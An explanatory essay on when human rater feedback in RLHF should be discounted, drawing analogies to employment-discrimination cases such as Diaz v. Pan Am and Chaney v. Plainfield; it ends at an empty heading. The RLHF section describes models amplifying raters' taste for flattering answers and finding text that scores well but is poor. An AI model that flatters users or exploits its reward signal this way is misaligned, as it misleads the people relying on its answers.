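# When should feedback from raters be discounted in AI training?

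## How ratings train a model and what it means to discount them

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on ratings. A rater is anyone whose judgment of an answer is used as data. Raters mark a model's answers as good or bad, or pick the better of two, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they liked. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI credited it in the announcement of ChatGPT. But some ratings reflect a slip or a prejudice, and some raters favor an answer mainly because it agrees with them. Discounting a rating means giving it less than full weight. Deciding when to do that is partly a statistical problem and partly a question about whose wishes a product should serve.

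### From comparisons to a score

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three steps for training a model with human feedback. Developers first take a language model that can only continue a text and train it on example exchanges until it answers questions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, was trained on little data by today's standards, with roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the last step.

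In a typical comparison, the rater sees one prompt and two answers. Developers prefer this to asking raters to write an ideal answer because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The choice is only relative, so the rater still picks an answer even though both may be wrong. The comparison data also loses much of what the rater thought. Anthropic's early interface offered eight grades, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but the company kept only which answer the rater preferred before training the reward model.

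The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects those numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. P depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If three raters in four prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.1.

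That gap is the same whoever the three were and whatever their reasons. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare the procedure to an election and find unusual features. Voters normally judge all the candidates, but each rater sees only a small subset of answers. Raters also may not resemble the public, and the reward model must score answers that nobody has rated. The formula assumes one scale of quality with random noise around it, so it cannot represent principled disagreement. Four people who each lean mildly toward A can produce the same 75–25 split as three who are sure of A and one who is sure of B.

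To score answers it wasn't trained on, the reward model has to extrapolate from features of the text, such as length, tone or vocabulary. If the sampled raters marked down a certain way of writing, the reward model can also mark it down in conversations those raters never saw. If their ratings were prejudiced, the scores can reproduce that prejudice while appearing neutral.

### From a score to behavior

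In the last step the model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers put a brake on this. The reward model only approximates what raters like, and a model trained hard enough against it will find text that scores well and is no good. So they subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Lambert derives what the ideal result of such training would be:

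P_trained(answer) = P_start(answer) × exp(r / β) / Z

P_start is the probability that the model gives this answer to the prompt before the step begins, and P_trained is the probability afterward. r is the reward model's score for the answer. β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and gives the score less influence. Z rescales the probabilities of all possible answers so that they add up to one. Real training only approximates this optimum.

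Together, the two formulas show how training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. If two answers were equally likely before training and the reward model fits the raters perfectly, the odds between the answers after training are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an answer that flatters the user to a plain one. With β at 1, the trained model would give the flattering answer over the plain one 55% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1 it would do so 88% of the time, and at 0.05, 98%.

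### Who does the rating

Much rating is paid work, and some of it now pays very well. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Not all of this work is rating, since contractors also write examples for models to learn from. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs grading models' answers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys that rate.

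Labs seldom describe their raters in detail, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes those behind a public dataset, *Community Alignment*. The 3,603 raters lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and a vendor paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. They were told to follow their own opinion, whereas raters who supply "preferences" often work from a rubric that somebody else wrote.

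Ordinary users also rate answers, by clicking thumbs up or down or by choosing between two answers shown side by side. Lambert notes that companies train on these ratings for some products and only use them to compare their models for others.

The remaining raters are AI models. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of an AI model's preference at under a cent. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement between raters on 300 sampled comparisons. Two humans agreed nearly 80% of the time, a human and an AI model about as often or more, and two AI models over 90% of the time. The paper treats this as a sign that AI ratings are reliable. It is some evidence of that, but high agreement can also come from correlated bias, which is bias that many raters share and that collecting more ratings does not cancel. Lambert's rule of thumb is that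 human data is noisy with little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. This seems to understate human bias, since his book also lists flattery, long-windedness and a taste for certain formatting among the biases that human ratings pass on.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much of training still rests on human ratings. In the September 2026 edition, Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown and that the industry regards its human data as a competitive advantage, which would explain the silence. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no figure for the volume of human preference data behind Google's Gemini models and nothing on whether Google filtered it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Google discounted any ratings.

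Training on graders' approval produced chatbots that were very good at sounding smart but too unreliable to be useful, according to an article excerpted on beSpacific, so labs looked for feedback that a machine could check. They found it in mathematics and programming, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time and is harder to fool than a reward model. But it says that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way. For such tasks developers increasingly use rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as explicit criteria that an AI judge assesses one by one and combines into a score.

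Developers therefore now rely less on human ratings for questions that have a right answer. They still rely on them for tone, tact, advice and contested subjects, where a rater's prejudice or vanity can also affect the ratings most.

### Four reasons to discount a rating

A rating may deserve less than full weight for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

| Reason | Example |
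|---|---|
| The rater is mistaken | A rater picks the more fluent of two medical answers and misses that its dosage is wrong. |
| The rater judges something other than what was asked | Asked which answer is more accurate, a rater picks the friendlier one. |
| The preference is sincere but should not count | A rater marks down a sound answer because it speaks respectfully of a religion he dislikes. |
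| The rater is lying to sway the result | A firm's employees vote down every answer that recommends a competitor. |

Mistakes are the most familiar problem, and they need not be random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions shift many raters' judgment in the same direction at once. It offers a way to audit for this effect, but the size of the effect remains an open question.

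A rating may also have no opinion behind it. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people asked the same survey question months apart may give nearly random answers, because they had no view and answered to be polite. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens when raters must score a greeting or a moral question they have never considered. In experiments on two datasets of ratings, they removed the raters who contradicted themselves most. The majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing almost anyone can flip a majority when opinion is nearly even. It is more telling that the inconsistency leaned in one direction, because collecting more data does not average out that kind of error.

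It is harder to catch raters who are answering a different question from the one intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could apply their own meaning consistently from week to week, so a consistency test would not reveal the problem. Their disagreement may look like a clash of values when the only cause is a badly worded instruction.

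Lying by raters has received less attention. Dai and Fleisig think strategic rating is a less pressing worry than strategic voting, because there are so many possible answers and the ratings produce a scoring rule rather than a single winner. They suggest that poor incentives, incomplete directions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than strategic raters. That seems right for paid raters with nothing at stake, but it is less reassuring where anyone can open an account and rate answers.

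Some sincere preferences should not count even though they have been measured correctly. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a preference as genuine if it is stable over time, survives rewording of the question, fits the person's other attitudes and predicts what the person does. A settled prejudice meets all of these criteria. A rater who looks down on a dialect will probably do so again next month, however the question is worded. Their scheme classifies such a response as a genuine preference, to be used as training signal. No test of data quality will remove it, so someone has to decide that it should not count and give a reason.

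### What a discount can look like

The bluntest way to discount a rating is to drop it. Lambert says that teams buying human preferences should expect to throw out a good part of the early batches for poor quality. Developers can also keep a rating but give it less weight. When they fit a reward model, each comparison normally contributes equally to the total error that training is meant to reduce, but they can multiply a comparison's contribution by a number below one. The weights can depend on who the rater is. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) mentions poststratification, a technique from opinion polling that adjusts a sample to match a population. If a group makes up 20% of the public but 5% of the raters, each of its ratings gets a weight of 4, and everyone else's get about 0.84.

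A developer can also correct a rating by removing a known distortion and keeping the rest of its information. In Dai and Fleisig's algebraic sketch, the quality of an answer is a sum over its features, and raters exaggerate some of them, such as length, by a certain factor. A developer who knew the factor could undo the exaggeration, but the factor is hard to know. Lambert says long-windedness and formatting habits are easier to detect and reduce in training than flattery is.

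Changing how raters are asked can address the problem before any ratings are collected. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that side-by-side comparison tends to favor assertive answers, whereas scoring each answer separately preserves more shades of opinion. Lambert raises another option, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman. One person writes the prompt and someone else judges the answers, so nobody rates a reply to their own opinions, but this makes long conversations impractical to rate.

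The last form is to override raters by rule. The developer writes a rule that an answer must or must not do something, and the rule applies no matter how many raters would have preferred otherwise. Only this form openly sets aside a sincere preference because of its content. The other forms can do this less openly, through the choice of which raters to drop or whose ratings to give less weight.

Employment law has dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Shops, airlines and restaurants depend on pleasing customers, and some customers would rather not be served by people of a certain race or sex. Courts have generally refused to accept those preferences as a defense for discrimination. AI companies also depend on pleasing their users, and they train their products on what users and paid raters like. Both kinds of business face the question of when they may act on a preference and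 when they must refuse, even when it is real, accurately measured and profitable to satisfy.

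## Customer preferences that courts have refused to honor

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal law against discrimination at work, forbids employers to refuse to hire people, or to treat them worse, because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin (known as protected characteristics). A narrow exception, the bona fide occupational qualification (BFOQ), lets an employer require a certain religion, sex or national origin where that is "reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of the business. The exception does not cover race.

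Neither Title VII's prohibition nor its exception mentions customers. In guidelines issued in 1965, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, said that an employer could not refuse to hire someone because its customers preferred the other sex, except in cases such as casting an actor. The customer-preference rule is the broader principle that an employer cannot defend discrimination by saying its customers wanted it. The guidelines did not bind the courts, and the airlines soon asked a judge to disregard them.

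### Pan Am's passengers

Celio Diaz applied to be a cabin attendant at Pan American World Airways in 1967. Pan Am rejected him because it hired only women for that job, and he sued for himself and other rejected men. The company admitted the policy, so the court had to decide whether being female was a bona fide occupational qualification.

Pan Am won at trial, and it had good evidence of what its customers preferred. The airlines' trade association had paid an outside polling firm to survey passengers. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida gave the results in *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways, Inc* (1970): 79% preferred a stewardess, 3% preferred a steward and 18% had no preference. Women also preferred stewardesses, by 69% to 5%. When the pollsters repeated the general question after a series of narrower ones, passengers again overwhelmingly preferred stewardesses.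 A preference this steady would do well on the consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose for raters.

To explain the result, the psychiatrist Eric Berne testified that passengers shut in a cabin felt anxious and that women were better at calming them. He said male passengers would resent a steward who seemed more masculine than they were and react badly to one who seemed less so. According to *'Male stewardess' just didn't fly*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece about the case, Berne also thought that airlines should cater to "standard American prejudices". Pan Am interviewed 25,000 to 30,000 people a year to fill about 1,000 jobs. The judge accepted an industrial psychologist's testimony that no practical test could pick out the few men with the right personality, and that an applicant's sex was therefore the best first filter.

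A footnote in his opinion shows that the survey also covered particular parts of the job. On a rough flight, 61% of passengers wanted a stewardess to ease the tension. In an emergency, 54% would rather have had a steward and only 25% a stewardess. The preference for women was mainly about comfort and reversed when passengers thought about danger, which the overall figure of 79% did not show.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that then covered Florida and Texas, reversed the judgment in *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways, Inc.* (1971) without disputing the trial judge's facts. The judges were willing to assume that passengers preferred women and that women on average did the soothing part of the work better. But they read the word "necessary" in the statute as requiring business necessity rather than convenience. Under that reading, an employer may hire only one sex when doing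 otherwise would undermine "the essence of the business operation". The judges reasoned that the essence of an airline is carrying passengers safely, and that pleasant service is "tangential" to that. Nobody had suggested that stewards made flying less safe, and Pan Am still employed 283 of them on foreign flights.

The judges thought it would be absurd to let customers' prejudices decide whether sex discrimination was valid, since Congress had passed the law largely to overcome those prejudices. They allowed a firm to consider customer preference only when it could not otherwise perform its primary function. Pan Am could still judge each applicant's warmth and tact, as long as it did not use sex as a proxy for them.

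The outcome depends heavily on who defines the purpose of the business. Pan Am said the attendant's main function was friendly service and reassurance, and it would have had a much better case if the court had accepted that definition. The Fifth Circuit instead set its own definition by looking at what an airline does for the public. If employers could set the definition, they could avoid the rule by writing their customers' tastes into the job description.

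### Southwest and the taste it had cultivated

Southwest Airlines tried a similar defense ten years later. In December 1970, before its first flight, the company had $143 in the bank and more than $100,000 in debts. An advertising agency advised it to adopt a youthful, feminine personality to appeal to businessmen. Its advertisements promised love, and attendants in hot pants served cocktails called "love potions". Southwest hired only women as attendants and ticket agents. When Gregory Wilson sued on behalf of a class of more than 100 men the airline had rejected, Southwest argued that its success depended on the image these women personified.

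Much of the opinion in *Wilson v. Southwest Airlines Co.* (1981), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, examines customer surveys. Southwest said its attendants were the "largest single component" of its success, but passengers in its 1979 survey ranked courteous and attentive hostesses fifth in importance, behind punctuality, frequent flights, helpful ground staff and convenient departure times. The surveyors had reached their conclusion about attendants by adding the percentages for two overlapping answers (6.49% and 5.60%) without allowing for passengers who gave both. Neither answer was about whether passengers preferred female attendants to male ones.

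A third survey, which Southwest's trial lawyers requested during the suit, was worse. Four in five respondents were men, and 59 of the 60 interviewers were women. The key question praised the airline's "Love Image" before asking whether passengers would still fly Southwest if men replaced some of the women. Judge Patrick Higginbotham gave the survey no weight. Southwest had not shown that the customer preference existed, whereas Pan Am had shown one but failed to justify acting on it.

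Better surveys would probably not have saved the policy. Using a two-step test drawn from *Diaz* and an earlier case about a telephone company, the judge asked whether the job required a worker of one sex and, if so, whether that requirement was reasonably necessary to the essence of the business. Southwest conceded that men could sell tickets, demonstrate safety equipment and serve drinks. The judge considered doing these tasks with love to be "the manner of job performance, not the job performed".

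Higginbotham also raised an objection that does not appear in *Diaz*. Southwest had "exploited, indeed nurtured" the taste it now offered as an excuse. After ten years of advertisements that featured only women, it argued that customers would be disappointed to find men. The objection applies to some extent to Pan Am too. Women held about 96% of cabin jobs at US airlines in 1967, which means many of the surveyed passengers must have had little experience with male stewards. When a firm acts on a preference for long enough, its customers may come to prefer what they are used to.

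### Clients abroad

Higginbotham compared Southwest with Wynn Oil, a California manufacturer that had persuaded a trial judge that only a man could direct its international operations. The judge found that the company's Latin American and Southeast Asian customers would not feel comfortable dealing with a woman, and that some would be offended if she held business meetings in her hotel room. Higginbotham treated this as the rare case in which customers' attitudes really would destroy the business. The comparison lost its support two months later, when the Ninth Circuit rejected the trial judge's reasoning in *Fernandez v. Wynn Oil Co* (1981).

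Delia Fernandez had worked as administrative assistant to the head of the international division. He testified that she performed many functions of his job, and that he had not promoted her because she was so valuable as an assistant. He also thought Latin American clients would react badly to a woman as vice president. When the post of director came open, his successor gave it to a man. (Some summaries describe this as a race case, but Fernandez's claim was about sex.)

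Wynn Oil still won, because the appeals judges accepted the findings that Fernandez was unqualified and that the man had a business degree and a strong record in management. But they added that the trial judge had been wrong to treat being male as a BFOQ. They found no factual basis for linking sex with job performance, and they refused to create a legal exception for international business. "No foreign nation can compel the non-enforcement of Title VII here," they wrote. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit cited an older New York case in which the courts would not let an employer turn away Jewish engineers to satisfy Saudi Arabia.

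The judges did not need any of this to decide the appeal, which makes it weaker as precedent. The Ninth Circuit still relied on it in *Gerdom v. Continental Airlines*, a later case about weight limits for stewardesses, for the rule that customer preferences unrelated to a worker's ability cannot justify discrimination.

### Matching workers to customers by race

A firm that sorts its workers by race cannot defend the practice as essential to its business, because the bona fide occupational qualification (BFOQ) exception does not cover race. The Eleventh Circuit's *Ferrill v. The Parker Group Inc* (1999) concerned a telemarketing company that called voters for political campaigns before elections. When a campaign asked, the company had Black employees call Black voters from one script and white employees call white voters from another. About a tenth of its get-out-the-vote calls were made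 this way. It also put the two groups in separate rooms to make supervision easier. Shirley Ferrill, a Black temporary worker, made race-matched calls for a candidate for governor in 1994.

The company argued that it could not have discriminated intentionally because it bore no ill will toward anyone. The trial judge agreed that it bore none, but the appeals judges held that a decision based on race is intentional discrimination even if the employer is not hostile. The practice did not qualify as affirmative action either, because the company had assigned Ferrill based on the stereotype that Black voters would respond to Black callers. The court upheld $500 in compensation, partly for the humiliation she described, but struck out a $4,000 punitive award because the company had shown no malice.

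In a footnote more permissive than the rest of its opinion, the Eleventh Circuit remarked that the company could lawfully have assigned calls by accent, speech pattern or dialect. In practice, those traits can divide workers along much the same lines as race. Ferrill had sued under Section 1981, a civil rights statute that covers only intentional discrimination (disparate treatment). Title VII also covers disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification, but Ferrill could not use it against the company because a temp agency employed her.

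Brenda Chaney was a Black nursing aide at Plainfield Healthcare Center, an Indiana nursing home. Her case began when a resident, Marjorie Latshaw, asked for only white aides. The home wrote "Prefers No Black" aides on the daily assignment sheet and barred Chaney from Latshaw's room. Obeying the preference also harmed Latshaw. When Chaney saw that Latshaw had fallen, she had to look for a white colleague instead of helping her up, Courthouse News reported.

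The home's defense was more sympathetic than an airline's wish to please businessmen. According to the law firm Taft's *Civil Rights Trump Resident Rights, Says 7th Circuit*, the home believed that Indiana's rules on residents' rights required it to honor residents' racial preferences. In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, rejected that reading and held that a resident's right to choose a caregiver does not require the home to assign employees by race. The judges suggested that a home could instead tell people before admission that it does not assign staff by race, and try to change the behavior of residents who object. They distinguished racial preferences from requests for an aide of the same sex, which the law sometimes allows for privacy.

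The appeals court held that the trial judge was wrong to throw out the case, as The Indiana Lawyer's *No summary judgment for health-care facility with racial-preference policy* explains. The ruling let Chaney take her claims to trial but did not decide them, although some accounts make it sound more final. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that writes for employers, describes the holding more exactly, saying that a policy of complying with patients' racial wishes can form the basis of a hostile work environment. It was enough that Chaney's employer reminded her every day, in writing, that her race made her unfit to help someone. She did not have to show that she had lost a job or a promotion because of the policy.

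### Why the firm has to refuse

Title VII regulates employers, not their customers. Passengers could still prefer stewardesses, and Latshaw broke no law by disliking Black aides. A customer's preference affects a worker's job only when an employer acts on it, so the law puts the duty on the employer. The employer's own lack of prejudice is no defense, because the worker loses the same thing whether the manager shares the customer's view or merely obeys it.

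The reasoning also rests on what Congress intended. If public prejudice could justify an employer's discrimination, Title VII would protect workers least where the public was most hostile to them. In 1969, the EEOC applied this reasoning to an armored-car company that had refused to hire a woman as a guard and driver, saying clients would lose confidence in its security. The agency replied that accommodating the clients would nullify the will of Congress.

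During the debate on the Civil Rights Act, Senator John McClellan proposed letting employers consider race or sex if they believed, on substantial evidence, that doing so would benefit the business or its good will. The Senate defeated his amendment by 61 votes to 30, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas recounted in the Southwest case. The vote supports the courts' reading, since customers' attitudes are a large part of any firm's good will. But it does not settle every case, because the senators who managed the bill had given a French restaurant's preference for a French cook as an example of a legitimate choice.

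The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar principle from the Constitution in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), a custody case. Linda Sidoti Palmore, who was white, had custody of her young daughter after a divorce. When she married a Black man, a Florida court gave custody to the girl's father because it expected the girl to suffer from social stigma. The justices reversed unanimously. They accepted that prejudice existed and that a child in a mixed household might face pressure from it, but held that this could not justify taking the girl from her mother. Private prejudice may be beyond the law's control, the Court reasoned, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect."

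*Palmore* binds judges and officials, not private firms, which are subject to statutes such as Title VII. But it goes further than the airline cases in one respect. Pan Am wanted to avoid displeasing its passengers, while the Florida court said it was protecting a child. The justices still refused to let other people's prejudice decide the case, even though ignoring it might hurt the child.

### A headscarf in France

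The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar answer under a different law. Asma Bougnaoui was a design engineer at Micropole, a French consulting company, and wore an Islamic headscarf. A client she had visited complained that the headscarf had upset some of its staff and asked that there be "no veil next time". She refused to take it off for client visits, and Micropole dismissed her in 2009. French judges asked the court whether such a wish could count as a "genuine and determining occupational requirement", the EU's rough equivalent of a BFOQ.

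In *Bougnaoui v. Micropole* (2017), the European Court of Justice ruled that an employer's willingness to satisfy a customer's particular wishes is subjective and cannot count as an occupational requirement. The nature of the work or its setting must objectively dictate such a requirement. The European judges asked whether the need came from the work or from somebody's wishes, whereas the American judges had asked how much the business needed the discrimination.

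But on the same day, the Court held in *Achbita v. G4S Secure Solutions* that a general ban on visible political, philosophical and religious signs does not directly discriminate if the employer applies it to everyone alike. An employer may defend such a ban by its wish to appear neutral to customers. A company that may not make one woman remove her headscarf because a client objects may therefore be able to use a general ban to stop all staff who meet clients from wearing one. In 2021 the Court tightened the test by requiring employers to prove a genuine need for a neutrality policy. This leaves a gap like the one the accent footnote left in *Ferrill*. Judges readily reject a customer's prejudice when an employer cites it openly, but have more trouble when the employer has turned it into a rule that names no group.

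### Diversity requests and foreign workers

The customer-preference rule does not depend on which group the customers favor. Diaz and Wilson were men, and in 2025 the EEOC restated the rule in two settings where the injured worker may well belong to a majority. One was diversity, equity and inclusion programs, which the EEOC addressed in March in *What You Should Know About DEI-Related Discrimination at Work*. It explained that an employer cannot justify a decision based on race or sex by an interest in diversity, even when clients request it. If a corporate client asks its law firm for a more diverse team and the firm takes a white lawyer off the case because of his race, the client's request is no defense.

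In November 2025 the EEOC applied the same reasoning to national origin. *Discrimination Against American Workers Is Against the Law* lists customer or client preference among the reasons that do not excuse an employer for preferring foreign workers, including people on temporary visas, to Americans. Both documents reflect the priorities of the agency's new leadership, and neither has the force of law, but on customer preference they repeat what the agency had held since the 1960s. The Supreme Court also ruled unanimously in June 2025, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, that members of a majority group need not meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else.

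### Who pays for customers' tastes

Firms can fairly complain that a manager who would gladly hire anyone can lose sales because of customers' prejudices, while those customers break no law and bear none of the loss. The economist Gary Becker analyzed this problem in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). An employer who turns away good workers out of his own prejudice tends to lose ground to rivals who hire them, but a firm that gives in to its customers' prejudice can gain a competitive advantage.

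The fullest judicial reply is in the Southwest case, where the airline argued that its primary function was to make a profit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas answered that every business aims at profit, so allowing that defense would soon nullify Title VII. The court also refused to count the threat of lost revenue as business necessity, because a struggling airline could then lawfully refuse to hire men while a prosperous competitor could not. The judge noted that Southwest had not proved it would lose money by hiring men. Its earnings had just risen from $17 million to $28 million in a year when most airlines lost heavily. Southwest hired men after the ruling and reported a profit every year until 2020. The disaster it had warned of did not happen, though the change may still have cost it some money.

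Refusing a customer preference also costs a firm less when every competitor must refuse it too. A passenger who wants stewardesses cannot leave Southwest for an airline that hires only women if no airline may do so. This is a reason to impose the duty by law instead of letting each firm decide, since a firm that refuses alone bears the whole loss.

The argument is weakest when some competitors are not subject to the law. Wynn Oil's clients in South America could have bought from a foreign company that sent a man, and the Ninth Circuit made no allowance for that. A firm in this position may lose business because of prejudices it does not share. But excusing the firm would shift the burden to the woman who lost the job, and Title VII puts it on the employer instead.

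## Customer preferences that the law has allowed

Judges have allowed some customer preferences about sex or religion. They have let a nursing home hire only women to care for elderly women, and nobody expects a theater to consider men for every female part. *Unfit to Be Seen* (Westergard, 2019) groups the preferences that courts accept under safety, privacy and authenticity. An employer who relies on one of these preferences normally has to prove that it fits the BFOQ exception.

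In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court described two ways an employer can justify excluding one sex from a job. The employer can show that hiring both sexes would undermine the essence of its business, the test from the Pan Am case. Or it can show a factual basis for believing that all or substantially all members of the excluded sex would be unable to do the job safely and efficiently. Perkins (2025) notes in *Title VII's Limits* that the tests overlap in practice, and that some courts also ask whether the employer had a reasonable alternative. The Court again read the exception narrowly in *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), which concerned a battery maker that kept fertile women out of jobs involving lead exposure. The justices agreed that injury to future children was a serious concern, but held that preventing it was not an essential part of making batteries.

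### Safety

*Dothard* itself upheld Alabama's rule barring women from prison jobs that involved close contact with male inmates. The rule excluded women from about 75% of the available guard posts. The trial court had rejected it as a product of stereotypes. The justices disagreed because the prisons were extremely violent and held many sex offenders. They reasoned that inmates would attack a female guard because she was a woman, so her sex would reduce her ability to keep order.

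Perkins points out that the evidence of attacks on women came from two incidents, involving a clerical worker and a visitor, and that the Court never considered how often inmates assaulted male guards. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that inmates might attack a guard for being a guard, and that guards of either sex keep order mainly through their authority and the threat of punishment. Given that evidence, his argument seems the better one. Nobody had asked the inmates whom they preferred as guards, but the ruling still allowed women to be kept out of some jobs because some men were expected to misbehave.

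The employer in *Kern v. Dynalectron Corp.* (1983) had much firmer evidence. It hired only Muslim pilots for helicopter flights to Mecca because, as Westergard recounts, Saudi law prescribed beheading for non-Muslims who entered the city. A federal court in Texas upheld the policy. A year later, in *Abrams v. Baylor College of Medicine*, another federal court in Texas rejected a medical school's argument that it could keep Jewish staff out of a program in Saudi Arabia because they might be in danger. Unlike Dynalectron, Baylor had only a vague fear and could not name a law or penalty.

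### Privacy

The Masonic Home of Delaware, a retirement home, hired only women as nurse's aides. In *Fesel v. Masonic Home of Delaware* (1978), a federal judge accepted that many female residents would not let a man attend to their personal needs and that some would move out. He also found that the home could not feasibly hire an extra aide to avoid the problem. An aide cannot bathe a resident who refuses, so the judge concluded that an aide's sex was crucial to the job. The Supreme Court allowed for this reasoning in a footnote to *Johnson Controls*, where it said that sex might be a valid qualification when privacy is at stake.

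Kapczynski (2003) argues in *Same-Sex Privacy and the Limits of Antidiscrimination Law* that the privacy exception is really an exception for customer preference. The judge in *Fesel* relied on what residents wanted and on what an extra aide would cost, and courts normally reject both justifications. She also finds that in many of these cases the employer would not have violated anyone's legal right to privacy. Even where someone had such a right, she sees no logical reason to tie it to the other person's sex. In 1982 a federal judge in Michigan similarly refused to assume that it is inherently worse for a prisoner to be seen naked by a guard of the opposite sex than by one of the same sex.

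The best defense of *Fesel* is that touching someone's body requires consent, while a steward can serve passengers who would rather have a stewardess. But consent cannot be the whole explanation, because the nursing-home resident in *Chaney* could also refuse to let a Black aide touch her, and the Seventh Circuit still would not let the home assign staff by race. Judges evidently regard modesty between the sexes as a decent norm and racial aversion as a prejudice.

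Kapczynski thinks judges protect same-sex privacy because they see it as fundamental to people's identity and as a safeguard against harm. She takes the fear and risk of sexual abuse seriously, but argues that employers can usually reduce them without segregating their staff. She also warns that the exception helps steer women into low-status jobs.

### Authenticity, and the missing exception for race

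The EEOC justifies its exception for casting actors by the need for "authenticity or genuineness". The judge in the Southwest Airlines case, in a passage that Kapczynski quotes, explained that where sexual entertainment is the main service, as with a topless dancer, the worker's sex and the service are "inseparable". That was not true of Southwest, whose main service was flights.

Hooters, a restaurant chain known for waitresses in revealing uniforms, is a harder case because it sells both food and sex appeal. It refused to hire some men, who sued and reached a settlement with it in 1997. Perkins found no authoritative ruling on the company's defense. A ruling would depend on whether the court thought customers were paying for the food or the sex appeal, and the company has an interest in how a court describes its business.

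Employers have no such exception for race. Westergard thinks Congress probably left it out deliberately, and the Senate's defeat of the McClellan amendment, which would have allowed it, supports that reading. Perkins infers that Congress thought differences between the sexes were more real than differences between races.

To deal with casting, two senators who managed the bill suggested during the 1964 debate that a director could ask for an actor with a certain physical appearance instead of a certain race. Westergard finds only two settings where courts have recognized that race might be a legitimate qualification, acting and law enforcement operations such as infiltrating an all-Black criminal group. Neither would help a firm whose customers were merely uncomfortable with a worker's race.

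### Customers' reactions to disabled workers

Courts have also accepted some customer preferences that do not rest on safety, privacy or authenticity. Waldman (2018) argues in *The Preferred Preferences in Employment Discrimination Law* that although customer preferences cannot justify discrimination in theory, the structure of federal employment discrimination law leaves "several openings" for them. These openings give employers a defense to conduct that would otherwise probably be unlawful. If she is right, courts accept these preferences partly because of how the law is structured, not just because individual judges make mistakes.

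Employers used to be able to refuse to accommodate a worker's religious practice if doing so would impose more than a trivial burden, and courts accepted a conflict with customers' preferences as such a burden. The Supreme Court largely ended this allowance for customers' preferences in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). It required employers to show a substantial burden and held that hostility to religion could not count toward it.

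The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 lets an employer exclude a worker who poses a direct threat to health or safety, or apply a job-related standard that is "consistent with business necessity". The Act does not mention customer preference, but Westergard argues that courts have created a covert exception for workers whom employers consider "unfit to be seen" by customers.

One of Westergard's examples is *Martinson v. Kinney Shoe Corp.* (1997), about a shoe salesman with epilepsy. His employer admitted that he was reliable and sold well, and that the store had lost no customers over his seizures. The Fourth Circuit still upheld his dismissal, which Westergard attributes to fear that the seizures might drive customers away. But the judges' stated reason was that the salesman could not guard the store during a seizure, so the case is weaker evidence than Westergard suggests. In a 2011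 case, a disabled doorman at a New York apartment building was suspended after residents complained about his body odor and bad breath. Both were possible symptoms of his disability, but the court treated them as separate from it.

A West Virginia case from 1989 is more explicit, though it arose under state law before the federal act existed. A company refused to promote a grocery store's assistant manager because it thought customers and vendors would dislike seeing her artificial eye. The state's highest court rejected her claim. The company objected to her appearance, which had nothing to do with safety, privacy or authenticity. That objection is much like the customer prejudices that courts refuse to honor in race cases.

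### Principle or familiar custom?

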